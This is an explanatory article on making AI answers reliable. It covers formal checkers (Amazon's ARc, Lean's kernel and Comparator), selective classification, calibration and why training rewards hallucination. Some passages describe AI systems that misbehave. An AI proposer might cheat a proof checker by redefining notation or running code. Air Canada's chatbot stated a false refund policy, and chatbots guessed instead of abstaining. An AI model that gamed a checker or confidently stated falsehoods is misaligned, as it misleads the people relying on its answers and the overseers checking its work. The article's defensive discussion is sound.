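# Verified components and trained calibration as ways to make AI answers reliable

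## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI's answer is true?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject. Some of the answers are false, and the false ones read much like the true ones. Developers have two broad ways of making the answers reliable enough to act on. They can release only the answers that a restricted program has checked against formal rules, and withhold the rest. Or they can train the general model so that the confidence attached to each answer matches how often answers with that confidence are right, and then withhold the low-confidence answers.

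With both approaches, some questions go unanswered. People also use the word "guarantee" for both, but with somewhat different meanings. An example helps to distinguish them.

### A refund question, put to two systems

Suppose that a customer writes to an airline's help desk: "You cancelled my flight. Do you owe me a refund?"

An airline that wants to formally check an AI's answers about refunds first writes its refund policy as logical rules. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, which describes a checker that Amazon built for this kind of work, gives the example rule that if a flight is cancelled, passengers have a right to a refund. The full set of rules is a **specification**, the formal statement of rules or claims against which a program checks an answer. That program is a **verified component**, a restricted program, such as a proof checker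 or a rule solver, that passes an answer only when a formal check succeeds. If a passenger asks whether they are owed a refund and their flight is on the cancelled list, "yes" follows from the rule. If the flight instead left five hours late and the rules don't cover delays, neither "yes" nor "no" follows, and the component confirms neither.

A general model answers from the customer's message, perhaps along with the policy in ordinary English, and needs no rule book in logical form. It gives a confidence with its answer, such as "yes, 92%". The airline sets a **confidence threshold**, the level below which the system withholds its answer. If the threshold is 95%, this question goes to a human clerk.

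**Abstention** is declining to answer a question or to confirm an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to a hedged or partial reply. It also distinguishes between abstaining because the question may have no answer, because the model may lack the knowledge, and because a reply may do harm. A confidence threshold deals mainly with lack of knowledge. Wen and colleagues note that whether a question has an answer is hard to express as a confidence score.

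A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence scores it is applied to. **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Language models are not automatically calibrated, and they tend to guess when they should abstain, because of how developers train and score them.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained a small model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the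 problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly worse than if it had attempted every problem. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct decision, was right 87.8% of the time.

### The reject option, from Chow to El-Yaniv and Wiener

Machines that decline to answer are decades older than language models. Engineers who built systems to recognize patterns, such as printed characters, called this a reject option. The machine sets a doubtful pattern aside for a person or a slower procedure to handle. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for doing this. For each pattern, the system computes the probability of every possible label. If the highest probability is below a fixed threshold, the system rejects the pattern; otherwise it outputs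 the most probable label.

The right threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the airline W on average, and passing a question to a clerk costs A. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so answering is cheaper than abstaining exactly when p is greater than 1 − A/W. The threshold is 95% if a mistake costs 20 times as much as passing the question to a clerk, and 99% if it costs 100 times as much.

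All this assumes that the probabilities are right. If a model's "95%" answers are right only 80% of the time, answers at the threshold are wrong four times as often as the airline expected. Chow analyzed the case where the underlying distributions are fully known, which is almost never true in practice.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from examples. Their definitions are the ones that researchers on language models still use. A selective classifier has two parts: a function f that produces answers, and a selection function g that sets, for each question, the probability of letting the answer out. Then

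coverage = average of g over all questions

selective risk = average of (loss × g) over all questions, divided by coverage

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In words, **coverage** is the share of all questions that the system answers or confirms, and **selective risk** is the share of the answers actually given that are wrong. The two trade off against each other, since a system can usually lower its risk by answering less.

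A system can avoid all errors by refusing to answer anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether it could answer some questions and still be certain of making no errors. Their strategy works like a new clerk who does not know which of a dozen refund policies is in force. The clerk looks at past decisions, crosses out every policy that conflicts with them, and decides only those cases on which all the remaining policies agree. The policy in force is never crossed out, so every case the clerk decides is decided correctly. With a finite list of candidate rules, the share of cases left undecided shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past decisions, and no other strategy that never errs can answer more.

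The result requires noise-free examples and a true rule that is on the list. With an infinite list, the guarantee can become useless. Even for simple linear classifiers, which divide cases by a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases in which any learner that ensures zero risk must reject everything. The clerk never consults a confidence score, so the strategy is more like a verified component than Chow's threshold, and its certainty likewise holds only under an assumption about the rules.

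### Counting errors in 1,000 questions

Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 questions. The system answers 400 of them, and 4 of those answers are wrong. Coverage is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Selective risk is 4 out of 400, or 1%. The error rate over all questions is 4 out of 1,000, or 0.4%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the last figure the generalized risk. It is selective risk multiplied by coverage, here 1% × 40% = 0.4%. The selective risk and the coverage can't be recovered from the product alone, as three imaginary systems show.

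| System | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| B | 40 | 4 | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| C | 1,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An airline could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.4% for any of them, but a customer who gets an answer from system B has a one in ten chance of being misled. Selective risk is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to act on an answer they have received, such as Traub and colleagues' example of a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted. Errors over all questions matter to whoever runs the service and wants to know how many undetected mistakes reach customers. The choice also matters in research. When Traub and colleagues averaged generalized risk instead of selective risk over all possible thresholds, the ranking of the methods changed on five of six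 data sets.

Neither figure covers the 600 questions that system A did not answer. If clerks answer those and get 5% of them wrong, they add 30 mistakes to the system's 4, so the help desk gets 3.4% of all questions wrong.

### Deductive, statistical and track-record guarantees

A **deductive guarantee** has the form "if the specification holds and the facts entered are correct, then the answer holds". It rests on logical soundness, the property that whatever a checker accepts follows from the specification. The guarantee has no error rate and applies to each individual case, such as a particular customer on a particular flight. It does not establish that the specification holds or that the facts are correct. The philosopher James Fetzer objected in *Program Verification* (1988) that even this conditional guarantee is too strong, because deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which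 is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a physical machine. For a refund desk, hardware faults are probably a much smaller worry than errors in the rules.

A **statistical guarantee** applies to questions from a given source as a whole, not to any individual customer's answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. Developers use a set of questions with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk under a limit, such as 1%, with a probability fixed in advance. The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that the questions used to set the threshold and the questions met later come from the same source in no special order. This assumption fails if the airline sets its threshold in a quiet spring and then receives many messages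 from passengers stranded by a winter storm. In the paper's experiments, a moderate change in the mix of questions caused the standard method to exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

A **track record**, such as 4 wrong answers out of 400, is a weaker kind of assurance. It describes past answers, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the underlying error rate. By the standard calculation, 4 errors in 400 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a true rate above about 2.3%. Salem and colleagues saw no violations for their own method in 500 trials with some models, but noted that this result would still fit a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Amazon's figure for its policy checker, more than 99% soundness on data outside its training set, is also a track record, even though the component inside performs deductions.

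Deduction is not always the best of the three. A valid derivation from last year's refund policy can mislead more customers than a model with an accurately reported 1% error rate. Much depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail and whether anyone would notice.

### What follows from the policy and what the airline owes

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book round-trip flights to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for the flights and applied. The airline refused because the policy on its bereavement page excluded requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found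 negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

A verified component that checked the chatbot's replies against the bereavement page before the customer saw them would have blocked the false reply, and Moffatt would have known the airline's actual policy before booking. But if Moffatt had asked three months later, after flying in reliance on the chatbot, whether the airline owed any money, the same component would have confirmed the answer "no". That answer would have followed validly from the page's rules and still been false, because the debt arose from a conversation and from the law of misrepresentation, and the page contained neither.

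Air Canada could add a rule about misleading advice, but the rule would have to state when a company has taken reasonable care and when a customer's reliance is reasonable. Help desk systems have no field for either. It was also unsettled which document governed. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract behind the ticket, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, an essay on computers and accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that a proof relates a program to a model, while the program acts in the world, and that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. He gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960, because radar signals were bouncing off the rising moon. A proof that the software was correct would not have helped, since the designers'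 model of the sky did not include moonrise. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is suitably modest in describing its checker, offering to verify that content is "consistent with your guidelines" rather than that it is true.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

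A general model's answer may also differ from what the model has, in some sense, worked out. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if all its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods.

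Evans and colleagues are cautious about saying that an AI system has beliefs. They would say so where ascribing beliefs predicts the system's competent behaviour and corresponds to the computations behind it, and they leave open whether the models of 2021 qualified. This is partly why they prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard. An outsider can test a system's truthfulness by checking its statements against the world, without examining its internals. They also note that if training rewards both honesty and a false statement, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

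Since nobody knows every truth, "Truthful AI" adopts the working standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Air Canada's chatbot looks like a clear case, because the correct policy was one link away. The tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care to ensure the reply was accurate, which did not require deciding what the chatbot believed.

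A verified component is meant to be truthful within its specification, and it doesn't need beliefs for that. Calibration is harder to classify. It compares stated confidence with outcomes, so a model may report its internal confidence honestly and still be badly calibrated. A calibrated model that answers with 60% confidence will be wrong four times in ten, but it hasn't misstated anything as long as the reader sees the 60%. If the interface removes the number and shows only "yes", the claim sounds far more certain than the model was. Evans and colleagues allow that a statement more likely true than not can still be unacceptable when its phrasing suggests too much confidence.

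They also point out that a system with no beliefs that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, much as a classifier that rejects every case has zero risk. They therefore propose requiring both that the system's statements be true and that it state the truth when asked. They compare these requirements to soundness and completeness in logic. For the help desk, the second requirement is coverage.

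## How does a verified component establish an answer?

A verified component usually checks an answer proposed by a language model or some other program, rather than working out the answer itself. Suppose a chatbot claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but confirming them takes one multiplication, and the result is equally certain whether the factors came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a random guess. If the chatbot had said 83 times 93, the multiplication would have given 7,719 and exposed the mistake.

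Nobody needs to trust the proposer, because a correct checker rejects its wrong answers. A weak proposer lowers coverage, since more of its answers fail the check. An accepted answer is reliable only if the checker has no bug that lets a false answer through and the specification states the rules correctly. If the question is asked in ordinary language, its translation into formal terms must also keep its meaning.

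That is often a good trade, because a checker can be small enough for programmers to read, test, and compare with a second one written independently. Nobody can tell whether a model will get refunds right by reading its billions of parameters. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calls the line between the language model and a deterministic checker a trust boundary.

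The arrangement is weaker if the proposer also writes the specification or the translation, because a mistake there can lead the checker to correctly settle a different question. Amazon's policy checker uses language models to write both, and people review the rules. In mathematics, a person can write the statement and leave only the proof to a model.

### Why some checks end without a verdict

Sometimes the rules don't settle the question, as with the flight that left five hours late under a refund policy that doesn't cover delays. More computing time won't change that. Similarly, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

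In other cases the rules do settle the question, but the search takes too long. Many solvers are built around a program that checks whether a set of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be met together, a problem called satisfiability. With 300 variables there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once and often handle far larger problems, but no known method is fast on every problem. In practice a solver has a time limit, and if it reaches that limit before finishing, it has not shown whether the conditions can be met.

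In some logics, no program can decide every question, however long it runs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A program that tries all possible proofs in turn will eventually find a proof of a statement if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever, so a user who stops it at a deadline can't tell whether the statement has no proof or the program needed more time.

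Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a weaker logic. Amazon's checker handles "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", together with arithmetic, comparisons and lists of named options. It leaves out "for every" and "there is" because Amazon judged that policies written for human readers seldom need complicated uses of them. But it allows multiplying unknown whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every equation of that kind, whether it has a solution. As a result, non-linear arithmetic may cause a time-out or a "too complex" result, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns.

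### Turning a park's price list into logic

Amazon's checker, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), works in two stages. The first turns a policy into logic, once, before any customer asks anything. The second checks each answer against that logic. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* illustrates both with the price list of an imaginary park:

- Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that.
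- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in blocks of five.
- If a visitor uses credits, the discount can't exceed 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

Translating ordinary language into a formal language by machine is called **autoformalization**. ARc splits the policy into passages and gives each one to a language model, which picks out the statements that logic can express. For each statement, the model writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If the result is malformed, ARc returns the error to the model for repair. The low-season rule comes out as

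if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

and the limit on credits as

2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount

Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so ARc groups variables with similar descriptions, merges each group and combines the rules into one policy model. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

Since any of these rules may be wrong, people can review them before use. An automatic check first flags unused variables and contradictory rules. For reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB, ARc uses fixed templates to put the rules into stilted "if … then" English, because a language model paraphrasing them could introduce new errors. ARc can also use the solver to generate test cases. Each outcome follows from the rules, so if a reviewer disagrees with it, the fault must be in the rules and not in the translation of the test.

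In the second stage, ARc has several language models, three in the standard set-up, translate a question and a chatbot's answer into premises (facts about the case) and a conclusion. For example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that will cover a visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it is not enough. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that the visitor has $35.40. The conclusion is "not isEntryAllowed".

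ARc then measures agreement by scoring each premise–conclusion pair by the share of translations that imply "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion". It compares meaning, so "the fund is at least $50" and "the fund is not below $50" count as the same. It excludes translations that contradict the premises, because a translation in which the visitor is not a senior would imply any statement starting "if the visitor is a senior" only because the "if" part is false. If all three models produce the pair above, it scores 1.0. If one of them instead concludes that entry is allowed, ARc records two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc proceeds only with pairs on which all three models agree.

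ARc's developers call this score a confidence, but a score of 1.0 means only that three translators read the text the same way, and they can all make the same mistake. Calibration concerns a different kind of confidence, the probability that the chatbot's answer is right.

### Why $35.40 can be enough

The natural way to check the chatbot's "no" is to take the largest discount, which leaves the visitor 35 cents short. The visitor does better by buying 15 credits for $9, although this lowers the discount:

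| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Admission to pay | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Covered by credits | none | $15.00 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| **Expense with 10% tax** | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

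The smaller discount raises the admission by $5.625, but the credits cover $15 of the admission and cost only $9, which saves $6. The visitor therefore saves a net 37.5 cents before tax and about 41 cents after it, bringing the total to just under $35.40. No other number of credits works, because five or ten save too little and twenty would exceed half the admission.

The solver returned two scenarios, both consistent with the price list and with everything the visitor had written. In one, the visitor buys three blocks of credits and gets in, and in the other, the visitor buys none and doesn't get in. The answer "No" therefore doesn't follow from the premises, so ARc doesn't approve it.

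ARc's developers gave the same exchange to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both judged "no" to be valid. Both did the sum without credits correctly, noticed that credits reduce the discount, and dismissed them without calculating the cost. These models are from 2025, and the best current ones would probably do the extra sum. Even so, a reader would have had trouble noticing the missing sum, since every number in the two explanations is right.

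ARc wouldn't have approved a plain "yes" either, because the scenario without credits is a counterexample. In everyday English, "Can I visit?" means "Is there some way to pay?", and the answer is yes. ARc's logic has no "there is", so the conclusion has to hold for every choice about credits that the premises leave open. An answer that states the condition, such as "yes, if you pay with 15 credits", removes the open choice. The two scenarios should prompt this kind of revision, and a chatbot can use them to rewrite its answer and submit it again.

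### ARc's seven verdicts

Let M be the policy model, P the premises and C the conclusion. The notation M ∧ P ⊨ C means that C is true whenever M and P are both true. A solver tests this by searching for a counterexample, which is a set of values for the variables that makes M and P true but C false. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, C follows from M and P.

ARc checks the conditions in the order shown and reports the first one that fits. The examples come from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, and most are about a company's leave policy.

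| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits | A reply with hundreds of interconnected claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Agreement between translations is below the threshold | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | A question about the weather |
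| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | An employee who is both full-time and part-time |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You qualify" after 3 months, when the rule requires a year |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "You qualify" after 18 months, under the same rule |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | "You qualify" after 2 years, when the policy also requires a form |

The last four verdicts depend on two searches, one for a situation in which the conclusion is true and one for a situation in which it is false. If the solver finds both, the verdict is Satisfiable, as in the park example. If only the first exists, the verdict is Valid, and if only the second exists, it is Invalid. If neither exists, no situation fits both the policy and the premises, and the verdict is Impossible.

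ARc has to check for Impossible before Invalid and Valid because contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion. Without that check, if a customer's premises clashed with the policy, ARc would report every answer as Invalid, even a correct one. If it also checked for Valid before Invalid, it would approve every answer instead. Amazon's researchers found such a clash when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Another granted a refund to anyone denied boarding. Both rules apply to a passenger turned away at the gate of a flight that then departed, so they contradict each other. ARc returned Impossible and identified the two rules. The original document listed denied boarding as an exception in a different section, and the automatic translation had missed the connection.

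Only Valid counts as an approval, and it covers only the parts of a reply for which the policy has variables. Invalid is a refutation, meaning that the rules imply the opposite. The other five verdicts are abstentions, and the remedy depends on the reason for the abstention. For Satisfiable, ARc supplies the two scenarios. For TranslationAmbiguous, it shows two conflicting translations and a case that fits only one of them, and the remedy may be a clearer question or a better-defined variable. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it lists the rules involved so that someone else can repeat the deduction with a different prover.

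According to AWS, ARc's checks return their findings without blocking content, and the customer's own software then shows the reply, rewrites it or asks the user for more detail. An airline that wants to release only confirmed answers has to program that rule itself. It also has to accept a delay, which averages between 5 and 15 seconds with three translations per check.

### What Lean's kernel checks

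ARc's solver has to search for scenarios and counterexamples. A proof assistant leaves most of the searching to the proposer and checks the finished proof, so it doesn't have to decide whether a proof exists. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies use widely. In Lean, a statement is a type, which is a kind of data, and a proof is a program that produces data of that type.

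In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair, a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the pair without swapping it, its type would be "if A and B, then A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

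For long proofs, people and AI systems use tactics, which are programs that fill in these low-level steps automatically, and build on Mathlib, a large library of proved theorems. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but each must produce a proof in the kernel's minimal language, which the kernel checks from scratch. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept a false theorem. According to *What is the kernel?*, the purpose of isolating a small kernel is to let users verify a proof without trusting the higher-level software that produced it.

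Lean can accept an incomplete proof. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as a temporary placeholder, or declare an unproved claim to be an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the double check marks that tell a user a theorem is proved still appear if the gap is in an earlier result the theorem depends on. A user can find these gaps with a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. For a complete proof, the list should contain at most three axioms, all standard in Lean's logic, such as the one that allows a mathematician to pick an element from any nonempty collection. A "sorry" in the proof or in any result it depends on appears in the list as an additional axiom.

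Lean also has a shortcut for long calculations, in which the kernel accepts the output of compiled code without redoing the work. The user must then trust the compiler as well. In recent versions, each such calculation also appears in the list of axioms, and external checkers can't confirm it.

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. An untrusted proposer is harmless only if it can't interfere with the checker, but a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it and can redefine notation so that a familiar-looking theorem means something else. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes a "challenge" file containing the statement and the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof, and the AI system submits its own file. Comparator processes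 the submitted file in isolation, confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge exactly, and rejects any axiom outside the permitted list. In its strictest mode, it then checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

Some risks remain even then. Lean's logic could be inconsistent, all the kernels could share a bug, the isolation could fail, or the person who wrote the challenge could have misstated the theorem. The last seems by far the most likely.

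ARc and Comparator both use redundancy, each for the part its designers had most reason to worry about. ARc duplicates the translators and relies on their agreement, because a park visitor's message can mean several things. In a mathematical proof competition, the statement is fixed in advance and the proposer may be trying to cheat, so Comparator duplicates the checkers instead.

### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

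The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen. For any viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its total energy stays finite.

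OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proposer's side of the work, in which about 10,000 AI agents worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the Lean version and have it verified. The Lean files in OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* come with instructions for running Comparator, so anyone with suitable hardware can check the theorem without knowing anything about the agents.

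A hard problem can still fall within a verified domain if someone can state it formally and a proposer can find a proof. The question about the late flight is far easier than Navier–Stokes, but the refund rules don't settle it, so ARc can't verify any answer a proposer gives.

The kernel's approval of a Lean proof also doesn't extend to a written proof that uses different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written paper with the Lean version and found that the arguments differ. For instance, one lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five because it reaches the bound by another route. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean proof doesn't certify it.

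They also show how this can happen with a much simpler problem. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. This repair helps someone who wants to establish the theorem, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the original argument worked. Any verified component that checks conclusions has the same limitation. For example, a Valid verdict from ARc doesn't show that the chatbot's reasoning was sound.

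Another result of 2026 concerns the search problem inside solvers. In 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, each condition involves three true-or-false variables. Checking a proposed solution is easy, since one goes through the conditions in turn, but finding one seemed to require enormous effort. Since 1999 many computer scientists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a Lean version. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

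2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but that bound also refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but wrote that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast." Other researchers had by then posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI had arranged for three specialists, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the result.

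This won't stop ARc from timing out. For a million variables, the fraction log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so if the unstated constant is 1, the exponent falls by only 3%. No one knows whether there is a method that solves every satisfiability problem quickly, which is the P versus NP question.

Anthropic released its own refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which also has a Lean version. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A checker can make such a result certain before anyone fully understands it.

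The same method works for old proofs. In August 2026, Claude wrote, largely on its own, what Anthropic describes as the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had originally proved in 129 pages. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, published by Anthropic, reports that the work took about eleven days and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing proof.

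### Certificates for the steps around a language model

Most of what people ask of language models isn't mathematics and has no formal rules for checking the answer. Koomullil proposes leaving the model's text unverified and checking the structured computations around it. A program that searches documents, weighs evidence or takes actions on a computer handles lists, scores and commands at many points, and Lean can prove properties of these. Each proof comes as a certificate, which is valid only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond the standard three and some openly declared assumptions.

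Koomullil separates two meanings of verification. Semantic verification, which he doesn't attempt, would establish that a diagnosis is correct and would require a formal theory of medicine. Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated condition, given the inputs. In one of his examples, a medical system breaks a recommendation into claims and reports 95% support for them. However, the drug label that the system retrieved contradicts one of the claims, that a patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range. The 95% score doesn't reflect this contradiction because it counts only support. Koomullil's certificate records evidence for and against each claim, and guarantees that the system releases nothing if the weight of contradicted claims exceeds a limit.

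In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, this method blocked every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the acceptable answers. A simpler method, which compared the similarity of texts, had to block at least 26.6% of the acceptable answers to catch every contradiction. But the certificate depends on a model correctly judging which passages support or contradict which claims. If that model is wrong, the guarantee provides little assurance, even though the arithmetic is correct. Koomullil names five such assumptions that no proof can remove, and argues that it is better to list them than to hide them in a confidence score.

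He also replaces all-or-nothing abstention with partial answers. If part of an answer fails, the system releases the subset of claims that still passes and has the greatest total weight, and it records the claims it dropped. A customer who asks about a refund and a baggage fee could get the confirmed half at once and wait for a clerk to supply the other half.

Checkers can also examine the reasoning a model produces before its answer. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into first-order logic and identifies the premises that step depends on. This addresses the gap that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes case, since a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. However, the method requires a faithful translation of every step.

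With AI agents, the proposal is an action such as deleting a file. The model submits the action in a fixed format, and a small program allows it only if certain preconditions hold. Koomullil tested this in an isolated file system with planted unsafe actions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, short of the 95% target he had set in advance, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The program applied the preconditions correctly in every case, but the preconditions didn't rule out all the unsafe actions. The log showed which conditions to add.

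## How is a model trained to know when it may be wrong?

When a general model answers the refund question with "yes, 92%", no checker has verified the answer. The airline has only the number to judge it by, and ordinary training gives a model little reason to get that number right or to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to how developers train and then score models. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

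*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, released in September 2025, presented a first version of the argument. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Several of the training methods described below were developed in response to the argument.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognizing one, and prove that the model can produce falsehoods even if the text contains none.

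Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of possible false statements and V the number of true ones. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, count that as the verdict "true", and otherwise as "false". Then

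error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. V/E is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, where 364 of 365 dates are wrong.

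The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is classifying a false statement as true. Each false statement appears on the test with probability 1/(2E). If the model classifies it as true, the model writes it with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as often as it appears on the test. The second is giving a true statement too little probability, so that it falls below the cutoff. Since δ is small, the total probability the model gives to statements below the cutoff must still closely match their share of the training text. The true statements among them can take up only a little of that probability, so false statements get the rest.

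The bound explains why some errors disappear with training and others don't. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched. Those rules recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to tell correct text from incorrect text. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, so a model that has never seen it can do no better than a 50% error rate on the test. The bound is twice that rate, or 100%, so if the model writes a date anyway, the date is almost certainly wrong.

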